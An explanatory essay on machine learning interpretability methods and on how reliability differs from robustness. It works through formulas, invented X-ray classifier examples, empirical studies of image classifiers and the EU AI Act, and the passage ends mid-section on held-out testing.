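# Using interpretability to check the reliability of machine learning systems, and how reliability differs from robustness

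## What interpretability is and why it is used to check reliability

Interpretability is the ability to present the workings of a machine learning system in terms a person can understand. This definition follows *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which also gives reasons for wanting interpretability. One of the many reasons developers, auditors and users examine a system is to judge whether it will keep giving good outputs once people depend on it.

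### Models, predictions and test scores

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. A computer sets the numbers inside the function (its parameters, or weights) by fitting them to examples, so a programmer does not write its rules by hand. The input might be a loan application, an X-ray or a sentence, and its features are its separate pieces, such as an income, a pixel or a word. The output is called a prediction even when it isn't about the future, as when a model labels an email "spam". A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. A neural network is a model made of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer takes as its input. A language model predicts the next piece of a text.

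To find out how good a model is, developers usually collect examples with known correct answers and split them at random. They fit the model on one part, the training data, and hold back the other part, the test data. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model predicts correctly.

Testing a model on held-out examples catches one that has merely memorised its training examples. But as Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the held-out and training examples come from the same collection, so any oddity of the collection tends to appear in both. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe a classifier that sorted messages from internet discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of the held-out messages. When they examined an individual prediction, they found that it relied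 on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which belong to message headers and have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages were in the atheism class. The 94% figure is therefore probably a very poor guide to how well the classifier would sort messages from elsewhere.

Conditions can also change because people respond to the model. Lipton describes credit scoring, where applicants can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount. This raises their score without changing their ability to repay, so a model that predicted repayment well on past data may stop doing so.

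### The argument from incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that interpretability helps when nobody can write down a requirement in full. An engineer cannot list every test that a semi-autonomous car must pass to count as safe, or every confounding factor that might make a credit scoring system discriminatory. A computer can measure and maximise accuracy, but not a requirement that nobody has fully stated. If the system can give its reasons, a person can instead check whether those reasons are sound with respect to that requirement.

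The argument depends mainly on the fact that people can often recognise a bad reason they would never have thought of in advance. With the discussion-group classifier, it is unlikely that anyone would have written a test for undue reliance on the word "Posting", yet almost anyone who sees that word at the top of a list of reasons will know that something has gone wrong. The argument also requires the stated reasons to be the ones the model actually used, which has to be checked separately.

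Doshi-Velez and Kim call the gap between the written problem and the real one incompleteness, and they distinguish it from uncertainty. Their example of uncertainty is an estimate of a missile's position that combines several measurements. Engineers can calculate how far off the estimate may be and reason formally about the error. Small data sets and poor sensors cause errors of this kind. Errors from incompleteness can't be calculated this way because their cause is missing from the problem statement. More data reduces uncertainty, but it would not have helped the discussion-group classifier if the new messages had carried the same headers.

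They list five situations in which a problem is incomplete:

- Scientific understanding: the goal is knowledge, and nobody has a complete way of stating what knowledge is.
- Safety: the system is too complex for anyone to test from end to end or to list all the ways in which it might fail.
- Ethics: a notion such as fairness may be too abstract to encode, and some biases come to light only after the fact.
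- Mismatched objectives: developers optimise a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical system aims at cholesterol control and ignores whether patients will keep to the treatment.
- Trade-offs: two well-defined aims, such as privacy and prediction quality, compete in ways that people do not fully know beforehand.

Outside such situations, Doshi-Velez and Kim see no need for an explanation, either because a bad result has no significant consequences or because study and real use have already given people enough grounds to rely on the system. Postal code sorting is one of their examples.

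Doshi-Velez and Kim list reliability and robustness among the properties that interpretability might help to confirm, alongside fairness, privacy, causality, usability and trust. They define the two together, as concerning whether algorithms reach certain levels of performance "in the face of parameter or input variation". This fits robustness (how little performance falls when conditions change), but it fits reliability less well if reliability means how probable an acceptable output is over the conditions for which people intend the system. They do not separate the two anywhere else, though they remark in passing that readers would be critical of a reliability paper that cited only accuracy statistics, so they presumably meant more by reliability than test accuracy. They claim only that interpretability "can assist in qualitatively ascertaining" whether such properties hold, not that it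 can measure them.

### What "trust" can mean

Many papers say that the purpose of interpretability is to create trust. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish trust in a prediction from trust in a model. A doctor may trust one prediction enough to act on it, while a hospital choosing a system has to trust that the model will behave reasonably in use.

Lipton doubts that even this is clear enough, and considers several meanings of trust. If trust is simply confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model already deserves it, and interpretability serves no purpose. Trust might instead be a feeling, since people may be more at ease with a model they understand, even if understanding it has no practical use. Or it might be confidence that the model will perform well on the real objectives and in real conditions, where these differ from those in training. Lipton's example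 is a model that forecasts crime to help police decide where to send officers. Someone could trust its forecasts to be accurate but not trust it to account for racial bias in its training data, or for its own role in perpetuating the over-policing of some neighbourhoods.

He adds a reading based on control, in which people might hand a task over to a model if they are comfortable with which cases it gets wrong, as well as how many. If the model errs only where people also err, handing over the task should not be expected to make the results worse. If it errs on cases that people get right, human supervision may always be worth keeping, even when the model's average score is high.

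The sense of trust most relevant to reliability is confidence that a model will perform well under its real aims and circumstances, followed closely by willingness to give it control. Feeling at ease with a model is poor evidence of reliability, since an explanation could produce that feeling without any change in the model. Lipton advises anyone who calls a model interpretable to specify what they mean. The same advice applies to the tools below, which people often mention together although they are used to answer different questions.

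### Models that people can read directly

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) divides interpretability methods into two groups. A developer can build a model in a form that makes it easy to see what it has learned, or can use "post hoc" methods to extract information from any model after training it.

A short rule list is a readable model. A lender using one might refuse anyone who missed a payment in the past year, approve the remaining applicants with income above £40,000, and refuse everyone else. An additive model calculates a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up, so a reader can see how income affects the score without considering age. Either form lets a person follow how the model gets from any input to its output. Lipton distinguishes being able to work through the whole calculation by hand in a reasonable time from being able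 to make sense of each part by itself. Each rule in a list of a thousand might make sense even though the whole list would take too long to work through. Developers therefore often limit the number of nonzero parameters, which Murdoch and colleagues discuss as sparsity.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) argue in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but that a complex model has to be explained using a simpler approximation of it.

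### Scoring the parts of an input

Feature attribution scores each part of a single input by its contribution to a single prediction. Three methods of computing these scores are common.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, is for finding which parts of an input count for or against a prediction in the neighbourhood of that input. It treats the model as a closed box and proceeds as follows:

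1. Describe the input by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of the parts removed.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Fit a linear model, in effect a weighted sum of the parts present, to those outputs, and let copies close to the original count for more.
5. Keep only a small number of parts and report their weights.

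In symbols, if $f$ is the original model, $g$ the linear one, $z$ an altered copy, $z'$ the record of which parts it still has, and $\pi_x(z)$ the closeness of the copy to the original input $x$, the fit minimises

$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

In one illustration of LIME, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as contributing to that prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare the list with what she knows.

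SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, is for finding how much each feature moved a prediction away from the model's average output. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. The gain from a feature depends on which other features one already knows, so the method averages over all the possibilities. Let $F$ be the set of features and $f(S)$ the output that one would expect knowing only the features in $S$. The score of feature $i$ is

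$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

For example, a model might output 1 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. For simplicity, we assume that its expected output is 0 unless we know that both symptoms are present. Learning about the fever first then changes nothing, but learning about it after the cough raises the expected output from 0 to 1. The fever gets the average of these two changes, which is one half, and the cough gets the other half.

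For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to a feature's weight times its distance from the average. Suppose a lender computes a score as 20, plus one point for each £1,000 of income, minus 10 points for each missed payment. The average applicant earns £40,000 and has missed one payment, which gives a score of 50. An applicant with £30,000 and three missed payments scores 20. SHAP assigns −10 to income and −20 to missed payments, which add up to the full drop of 30. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of additive scores sums to the output in this way, gives zero to absent features, and never lowers a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice programs estimate the sum from samples. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still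 ranks Shapley values among the most popular approaches to explaining models.

Input gradients show where a very small change to the input would alter the output most. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied them to image classifiers by computing the derivative of the network's score $S_c$ for a class $c$, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel of the image $I$. The size of the derivative, $|\partial S_c/\partial I|$, sets the brightness of that pixel in a saliency map. If slightly lightening a pixel near the dog's ear shifts the score a hundred times as much as the same change to a pixel in the sky, the ear pixel is a hundred times as bright in the map. Computing the whole map takes one backward pass through the network. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes saliency maps similarly and adds Grad-CAM, a variant that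 works on one of the network's later layers. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each of the layer's channels, uses the averages as weights to sum the channels, and keeps only the positive part. This produces a coarser heat map of the regions that contribute positively to the class score.

### Asking what would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation leaves the workings of the model alone and states what would have had to be different for the output to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and did not get a loan, and who would have got it with an income of £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for an altered input $x'$ that brings the output close to the desired value $y'$ while staying as near as possible to the real input $x$. It minimises

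$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

and raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough. The distance $d$ is a matter of choice. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies, because this tends to produce explanations that change only a few things.

Wachter and colleagues tried their search for counterfactuals on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race. For one Black student with an exam score of 28.0 and a below-average predicted grade, the search returned a counterfactual that changed the exam score to 33.5 and the student's race to white. So the prediction for that student depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because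 it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

### Reading and changing activations

Attribution and counterfactuals relate a model's inputs to its outputs. Researchers examine what happens in between by reading or changing the model's activations.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of a model's input from the model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the example of a model that judges whether a text is positive or negative in tone. A researcher runs texts through the model, saves the activations from one layer, and trains the probe to predict from these alone whether each word is a noun, a verb or something else. If the probe does well on new examples, the layer holds information about parts of speech. The name goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which introduced a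 linear version and reported that the classes became steadily easier to tell apart in deeper layers. A probe shows what information can be extracted from the activations. As Belinkov stresses, it does not show whether the original model uses that information, because the researcher trains the probe separately and the result does not depend on the model's own task.

To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and observe the effect on its output. The simplest method, ablation, sets some activations to zero to see whether the behaviour breaks. Activation patching is more selective, and the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats it as the main causal technique of this kind. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".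 The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. She then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, replaces the activations at one place with the saved ones, and observes how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this at different places shows where the model handles the identity of the landmark. The choice of the other sentence determines what the experiment can locate. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would show where the model handles the language of the prompt, because the landmark would stay the same.

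*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets people without a research background both read and change a model's internal states. The tool displays the words closest to a given state. At the word "Tower" in a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, the state at layer 20 is closest to "France", with "Paris" third. When a user drags that state into the same layer of a run about the Colosseum, the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

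What a swap shows also depends on its direction. If copying activations from a run that gives the right answer into a failing run brings that answer back, those activations were sufficient to restore it. If copying activations from the failing run into the successful one removes the right answer, the activations they replaced were necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that neither result implies the other.

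## How reliability differs from robustness

Attribution scores, counterfactuals and experiments on activations all give some account of how a model reached an output, but whether that account is reassuring depends on whether one is checking reliability or robustness. Reliability is the probability that a system gives an acceptable output over its specified conditions and period of use. Robustness is how little its performance falls when a specified condition changes within a specified range. People use the two words almost interchangeably in ordinary speech, and often in research, but a system can be very reliable and not very robust, or the reverse. If a hospital finds that its X-ray classifier depends on the contrast settings of one scanner, it has learned something about how a new scanner might affect the results, but perhaps nothing about how often the classifier is right today.

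### Engineering definitions

The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide from NIST, the US standards institute, for organisations that build or use AI. It defines reliability as the ability of an item to "perform as required, without failure" over a stated period and in stated conditions, a definition taken from ISO/IEC TS 5723:2022. It defines robustness as the ability of a system to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Reliability applies to the conditions of expected use, while robustness extends to uses that nobody anticipated, where a system should at least keep harm to people low.

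CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, quotes both definitions and points out that they leave a lot undefined. Someone still has to decide what "as required" means for a particular system and which circumstances the "variety" includes.

An older pair of definitions comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which treats dependability as a general concept that covers reliability, availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. It defines reliability as continuity of correct service, and robustness as dependability with respect to external faults, which originate outside the system. A program that crashes after a week because it slowly uses up its own memory lacks reliability. If it crashes because a user gave it a damaged file, it also lacks robustness.

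These definitions need some adjustment to fit machine learning. For conventional software, engineers can usually specify correct service and treat any departure from it as a failure. But a classifier makes some mistakes even when it works as well as its developers hoped. If it is right on 97% of images and its errors are independent, the probability that it classifies 100 images without a mistake is $0.97^{100}$, or just under 5%. If "without failure" were taken literally, nearly every classifier would count as unreliable within a day. One can instead measure the probability that a single output is acceptable, or reserve the word "failure" for something worse than one wrong label.

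The required probability also depends on the setting. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian et al., 2023) mentions that aviation sometimes requires failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour, while some medical settings tolerate far higher rates because the alternative treatment is also risky.

### Robustness as a relation between things

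The phrase "a variety of circumstances" does not give an engineer anything to test. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a more exact account. They observe that people call a coffee machine robust as if robustness were a property of the machine alone, and argue that the word means little until one says what stays stable and under which changes. Their definition has four parts:

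- The target is the thing that should stay stable, such as a model's accuracy in use.
- The modifier is the thing that changes, such as the type of scanner.
- The domain is the set of changes to the modifier that one cares about.
- The tolerance is how much the target may move.

A target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ over a domain $D$, with tolerance $\alpha$, if

$$d\bigl(T,\;T_{do(M=m)}\bigr)\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } m\in D$$

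Here $d$ measures the distance between the target before and after the change. The notation $do(M=m)$ comes from the study of causation and means that somebody sets the modifier to $m$, rather than just observing that it has that value. For example, hospitals often use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to move, so a model might do worse on portable images because of the patients rather than the machine. To find out what effect the machine has, one would have to image comparable patients on both kinds of machine. Freiesleben and Grote add that a model can be robust to a change nobody carries out, as long as the target would stay stable if someone did.

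The domain and the tolerance depend on the application. A tool that supports clinical decisions should have a much smaller tolerance than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. No model is robust over every possible domain, since every model's performance drops under some conditions. A claim that a model "is robust" is therefore incomplete without a domain and a tolerance.

Freiesleben and Grote use the definition to bring together several problems that researchers tend to study separately. In a field study in Thailand, a model for diagnosing eye disease from photographs of the retina could not grade many of the images because clinic staff had taken them in poor light, even though the model had matched certified specialists during training. Here the modifier is the lighting. In a label shift, the modifier is how common each answer is. When an attacker alters images on purpose,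 the modifier is the alteration the attacker chooses. A model can also change its own conditions, for instance if high-risk patients begin to avoid a hospital because they know that a model informs its triage. The target can be a single prediction or an explanation of a prediction, instead of the model's overall accuracy.

The definition gives a yes or no answer, but it is easy to turn into a matter of degree by finding the smallest tolerance the model would satisfy, which is the largest change over the whole domain. When the target is accuracy, it is more sensible to count only losses. A distance also counts improvements, so a model whose accuracy rose sharply on a new scanner would fail the test.

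Freiesleben and Grote also distinguish robustness from generalisation in the usual sense, which is low error on new data from the same source as the training data. Good generalisation provides assurance only while the environment stays the same. Their contrast between robustness and uncertainty measurement is especially useful for separating robustness from reliability. An uncertainty estimate weights each possible situation by how likely it is, whereas a robustness test counts every situation within the domain equally, so a model can fail because of a single unlikely case. Reliability is like uncertainty in that rare conditions affect it only a little.

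### Two X-ray classifiers

Both properties can be written as short formulas. Let $c$ stand for a condition of use, $w_c$ for the share of cases that arise under it, and $a_c$ for the model's accuracy there. If an acceptable output is simply a correct one, reliability is the expected correctness over the conditions of use:

$$R=\sum_c w_c\,a_c$$

For robustness, choose a baseline condition with accuracy $a_0$ and a set $C$ of changed conditions that includes the baseline. The worst loss of accuracy is

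$$L=\max_{c\in C}\,(a_0-a_c)$$

and the model is more robust the smaller $L$ is. The shares $w_c$ appear in the formula for reliability but not in the formula for robustness.

Suppose that a hospital is choosing between two invented classifiers that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The hospital has a main scanner and a portable one. Model 1 is right on 99% of images from the main scanner but only 50% of those from the portable one. Model 2 is right on 93% of images from either. When 5% of the images are portable, the reliability of model 1 is

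$$0.95\times0.99+0.05\times0.50=0.9655$$

or 96.55%, compared with 93% for model 2. Model 1 is therefore the more reliable of the two in this hospital. But its accuracy falls by 49 percentage points when the scanner changes, while that of model 2 does not fall at all, so model 2 is the more robust.

The reliability of model 1 is $0.99-0.49p$, where $p$ is the share of portable images. This equals 0.93 when $p$ is about 12.2%. Above that share, model 2 is also the more reliable model.

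| Share of portable images | Reliability of model 1 | Reliability of model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 93.0% |
| 5% | 96.55% | 93.0% |
| 12.2% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 84.3% | 93.0% |
| 50% | 74.5% | 93.0% |

Only the hospital's habits change from one row of the table to the next. Both models and their robustness stay the same. A developer could therefore report a reliability figure for model 1 that is correct for one hospital and badly wrong for another with the same two scanners.

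The formulas are related in a simple way. Because the shares add up to one, we can rewrite reliability as

$$R=a_0-\sum_c w_c\,(a_0-a_c)$$

Reliability equals the accuracy under the baseline condition minus the accuracy lost under each change, weighted by how often that change occurs. For model 1, this gives 99% minus 5% of 49 points, which is again 96.55%. A lack of robustness to a change therefore reduces reliability only in proportion to how often that change occurs. A robust model can still be unreliable if its baseline accuracy is low.

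The two properties also require different tests. The hospital can estimate reliability by drawing cases at random from its normal work. In a random sample of 200 images, about 10 would be portable, and model 1 would make about 7 errors (5 of them on portable images) compared with about 14 for model 2. This sample is a reasonable basis for comparing the models' reliability but a very poor one for judging model 1's accuracy on portable images, because 5 right out of 10 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 20% to 80%. To measure robustness, the hospital has to deliberately collect far more portable images than a random sample would include.

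If the hospital knows its share of portable images and expects it to stay at 5%, reliability seems the better figure for choosing which model to buy, though staff might reasonably refuse to use model 1 on portable images at all. If an epidemic could fill the wards with patients who cannot be moved, the share might rise well past 12%. Model 2 then has the advantage that the hospital does not have to predict the share.

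### A classifier that always gives the same answer

A third program, which answers "no pneumonia" for every image, is useless even though it is perfectly consistent and perfectly robust. It gives the same answer each time it is run on the same image, and its prediction stays the same if the scanner, the lighting or every pixel in the image changes.

If one patient in ten has pneumonia, the program is right 90% of the time, only 3 points below model 2, even though it is wrong about every patient with pneumonia. The hospital therefore has to decide what counts as an acceptable output before it calculates reliability, and should probably calculate it separately for ill and healthy patients.

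Freiesleben and Grote note that if no change to the modifier affects the target, the modifier is not a cause of the target and robustness is trivial. They also call good generalisation under familiar conditions a necessary condition for robustness. But their formal definition doesn't include this requirement, and the constant program satisfies the definition when the target is its prediction. It is probably clearer to treat the requirement as a precondition for caring about robustness. They say something similar elsewhere, where they write that an analysis of robustness is only meaningful once a model performs well enough.

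Whether a program is robust also depends on which of its properties is being assessed. The program always answers "no pneumonia", so its predictions are robust to any change in the patients, but its accuracy still depends on how many of them have pneumonia. If that share rises from 10% to 30%, its accuracy falls from 90% to 70%.

### How authors relate the two properties

Authors disagree about how the two properties fit together, and much of the disagreement comes from what they include in the conditions of use.

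Some writers treat reliability and robustness as one requirement, as Doshi-Velez and Kim did. This is harmless when the conclusion is only that a system should work well, but it does not help someone choose between the two X-ray models, since each is better in one respect.

Heim, Wright and Shriver (2025), in *A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning*, instead treat a lack of reliability and a lack of robustness as separate causes of failure. They aim to let practitioners define why a model fails from first principles and connect this to established engineering concepts. The division is attractive because the two causes might need different remedies. If model 2 makes too many mistakes on both scanners, the hospital needs a better classifier. If model 1 makes too many on the portable scanner, more training images from that scanner might be enough. But sorting failures this way requires a boundary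 between normal and changed conditions. A hospital that uses its portable scanner every day might regard portable images as normal, and model 1's mistakes on them would then count as a lack of reliability.

Another approach treats robustness as part of reliability. According to a draft ISO/IEC standard on assessing neural networks, robustness is a sub-characteristic of reliability in the ISO/IEC 25059 quality model. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also treats robustness as one dimension of reliability for AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools.

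*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) proposes a formula for this approach, in the context of aircraft safety. It splits a model's expected error on new inputs, $R_p(f)$, into two portions:

$$R_p(f)=R_p^{(r)}(f)+R_p^{(g)}(f)$$

The portion marked $r$ is the error from failures of robustness, and $g$ is the remainder. (Here $R_p$ is error, not reliability.) The paper proposes this split as future work and does not measure either portion, but the X-ray example shows how it could work. Model 1 has a total error of 3.45% when 5% of images are portable. Its error would be 1% if it did as well on the portable scanner as on the main one, so we can attribute the other 2.45% to a lack of robustness. All of model 2's 7% error belongs to the remainder. An engineer with an overall error limit could then set a separate limit for each portion.

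The same paper makes a stronger claim, that failures under altered or abnormal inputs result from an inadequate definition of the conditions of use. Engineers of conventional aviation software already treat a lack of robustness as a fault in the requirements. If the conditions of use had included portable images and their frequency, a reliability test would have covered them. The claim seems right for changes that people can foresee, but less convincing for the unforeseen changes NIST had in mind when it extended robustness to unanticipated uses. Nobody can give a frequency for a condition they haven't thought of, so robustness remains a separate concern for these changes. Looking at how a model works could also help most here, since a person who sees what the model depends on may think of a change that the requirements left out.

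Grote, Genin and Sullivan define reliability more narrowly in one section of their survey, *Reliability in Machine Learning*, as a model's accuracy on new samples from the same distribution as its training data. They discuss robustness separately, as what one hopes for when the distribution changes. By this definition, if model 1 had been trained only on main-scanner images, its reliability would be 99% in every hospital, whatever its accuracy on images from the portable scanner. But the survey as a whole uses "reliability" more broadly, for everything from statistical guarantees to how doctors combine a model's output with other evidence.

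A document from the Bureau of Indian Standards on assessing the reliability of AI systems uses a still narrower definition. It describes the assessment as an estimate of failure-free operation for a given period in a specific context, which does not determine whether an output is factually correct or robust. A system that ran without interruption but gave wrong answers might pass. This is close to what reliability means for a server or a power supply, but it is of little use to someone deciding whether to believe a diagnosis.

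Vandenburgh (2023), as summarised by Grote and colleagues, argues that a guarantee of predictive accuracy is not enough for a person to gain knowledge from a model. A person can have a true and justified belief and still be right only by luck, so many philosophers require that a belief also be "safe", which means roughly that the person could not easily have been wrong. For Vandenburgh, a model must also be robust in a similar sense, by registering the right features and predicting accurately in situations that could have occurred but did not.

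According to Grote and colleagues, Buijsman (2023) starts from process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The theory does not specify which circumstances count when measuring how often the process succeeds. Buijsman argues that a process need only be reliable over a local range of circumstances similar to the actual ones, provided that the range is large enough to show that the link between input and output is not an accident.

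In the X-ray example, Buijsman's proposal gives a sensible result that the overall average hides. Suppose that model 1 correctly reports pneumonia in an image from the portable scanner. The model is right on 96.55% of all the hospital's images, but on only half of the similar images, meaning those from the portable scanner, so a doctor who relied on the report would have been lucky. The same report on a main-scanner image would be well supported, even though the model is not robust to a change of scanner. Reliability over Buijsman's local range therefore probably requires less than robustness over both scanners, but more than a high average. Choosing the measure of similarity is difficult, since any image is similar to others in many ways. Grote and colleagues also wonder whether conditions of this kind, which concern what might have happened, are compatible with good statistical practice.

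### Whether models that do well on one measure do well on others

The X-ray models are invented, so they show only that reliability and robustness can come apart. Corso and colleagues examined how far different measures come apart in real models. They analysed 234 existing image classifiers and trained another 287, using three tasks: recognising animal species in pictures from wildlife cameras, classifying land use in satellite images, and detecting cancer in microscope images of tissue. The tasks have built-in changes of condition. The test images come from different cameras, later years or different hospitals. For each model the study computed five scores, all of which it treats as aspects of reliability:

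- Familiar accuracy is the share of correct answers on new images from the same sources as the training images.
- Robustness to distribution shift is accuracy on changed images divided by familiar accuracy, averaged over two natural changes and one artificial corruption of the images.
- Adversarial robustness is accuracy after an attack divided by familiar accuracy, where the attack may alter each colour value in an image by up to 3 steps out of 255.
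- Calibration is how well the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the images for which it states 80% confidence.
- Out-of-distribution detection is how well one can tell from the model's outputs that an image does not belong to the task at all, such as a satellite picture given to the cancer classifier.

Corso and colleagues sorted the models into seven groups by how developers had made them, such as by fine-tuning or by combining several models. They subtracted each group's average from its members' scores so that differences between methods would not create a correlation. For every pair of scores, they then calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in one score explained by a straight-line relation with the other. Most values were below 0.2. The pair closest to the distinction between reliability and robustness was accuracy on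 familiar data and robustness to distribution shift, with values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.07 on the three tasks. Robustness to distribution shift also had almost no relation to adversarial robustness, with values of 0.02 or less.

There were exceptions. Models that were more robust to distribution shift tended to be better calibrated on all three tasks, with values between 0.2 and 0.32. This pattern seemed to come mainly from the fine-tuned models. Accuracy on familiar data was related to calibration on the cancer task (0.37), and more accurate models had a weak tendency to be less robust to attack.

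Accuracy under familiar conditions can still help predict accuracy under changed conditions. On the wildlife and satellite tasks, models with higher familiar accuracy also tended to be more accurate on changed images, and the relation was close to a straight line. It was much looser on the cancer task. The robustness score removes most of this effect by dividing by familiar accuracy. If a hospital only wants to know which of two models will be more accurate at a new site, what matters is the level of accuracy there. Robustness matters when the hospital wants to know how much accuracy it will lose by moving to the new site, and familiar accuracy seems to be a very poor guide to that.

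The study also averages the five scores, with equal weights, into a "holistic reliability" score. The average is convenient for comparing training methods, but it isn't the probability of an acceptable output. With only the scores for familiar accuracy and robustness to distribution shift, model 1 from the X-ray example would score 0.99 and about 0.51, averaging 0.75, and model 2 would score 0.93 and 1, averaging 0.965. Model 2 would score higher even for a hospital that never used its portable scanner. Corso and colleagues do say that the application should dictate the weights. They also average over the three kinds of distribution shift, whereas Freiesleben and Grote would require a model to stay within tolerance under every change in the domain. A model that kept all its accuracy under two changes and half of it under the third would average 0.83, though it might be far outside the tolerance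 for the third.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) later compared 326 models on nine qualities, using a standard collection of photographs in a thousand categories. Its results partly contradict those of Corso and colleagues. Most of the qualities improved together, with calibration the main exception, and more accurate models tended to be more robust both to attack and to changes of style, such as sketches in place of photographs. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Corso and colleagues removed the differences between groups of models, while Hesse and colleagues calculated correlations over all their models at once. Those models included older and newer designs and had small and large training sets, and a larger training set improved most of the qualities. It may well be that better methods improve many qualities at once and that, among models made in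 a similar way, one score is a poor predictor of the others. Corso and colleagues also found that starting from a model already trained on other data improved several of their scores.

Hesse and colleagues agree with the earlier study on one important point, finding no statistically significant correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to image corruptions or changes of style. In their comparisons of training methods, the longest version of one family of training recipes raised the average share of accuracy that models kept under attack from 0.12 to 0.47. It also reduced the share they kept on corrupted images from 0.50 to 0.06, a loss that a test using only attacks would have missed.

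Their data also include a case similar to that of the two X-ray models. Vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, averaged 74% accuracy on ordinary photographs, while comparable standard models averaged 81%. When the style of the images changed, the vision-language models kept all of their accuracy on average, but the standard models kept only 56% of theirs. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate that the standard models would be right on about 45% of images in a changed style. The vision-language models would then be more reliable if more than about one in five images were in a changed style.

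### The robustness duty in the EU AI Act

The ambiguity of these words becomes a practical problem when a law uses them. Article 15 of the EU AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The article does not use the word "reliability", and the Act's list of definitions does not include robustness. The article also requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and mentions backups as one way to achieve this.

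It is unclear what this would require of the X-ray models. A regulator who took robustness to mean a small loss of accuracy when the scanner changes would prefer model 2. One mainly concerned with consistent performance over the system's lifetime might accept model 1 in a hospital where the share of portable images stayed low. The Act also requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, along with any foreseeable circumstances that might affect it. A provider that gave only the 99% figure, without mentioning portable scanners, would leave out what matters most to a buyer.

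Machine learning researchers usually count resistance to deliberately altered inputs as a kind of robustness, but Article 15 deals with such inputs under cybersecurity. A test report that showed good "adversarial robustness" might therefore be evidence for the cybersecurity duty but very little evidence for the robustness duty, especially since the two kinds of robustness were only weakly related in the studies of image classifiers.

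CSET, which funded the work by Corso and colleagues, concludes that a single technical specification or testing procedure for reliability would be a mistake. It advises those who write the standards for the Act to decide which aspects of reliability matter for each use and how to test for them. That seems right, though it leaves the standards bodies much work. A usable requirement for the X-ray classifier would have to specify the scanners, how much accuracy the system may lose on each, and a minimum overall accuracy on a stated mix of images.

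The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026 for most uses. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

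## When testing is enough and when an explanation is needed

The hospital choosing between two X-ray classifiers could compare their reliability without knowing how either worked. It only had to count each classifier's mistakes on images drawn at random from the hospital's normal work. Explanations take effort to produce and read, so it makes sense to work out what a test establishes before asking for an explanation.

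### What a held-out test proves

Suppose that a developer has finished a model, and that someone then draws $n$ new cases independently and at random from the conditions of use. Let $A$ be the model's true accuracy under those conditions and $\hat A$ the share of the $n$ cases that it gets right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the probability of a misleading sample:

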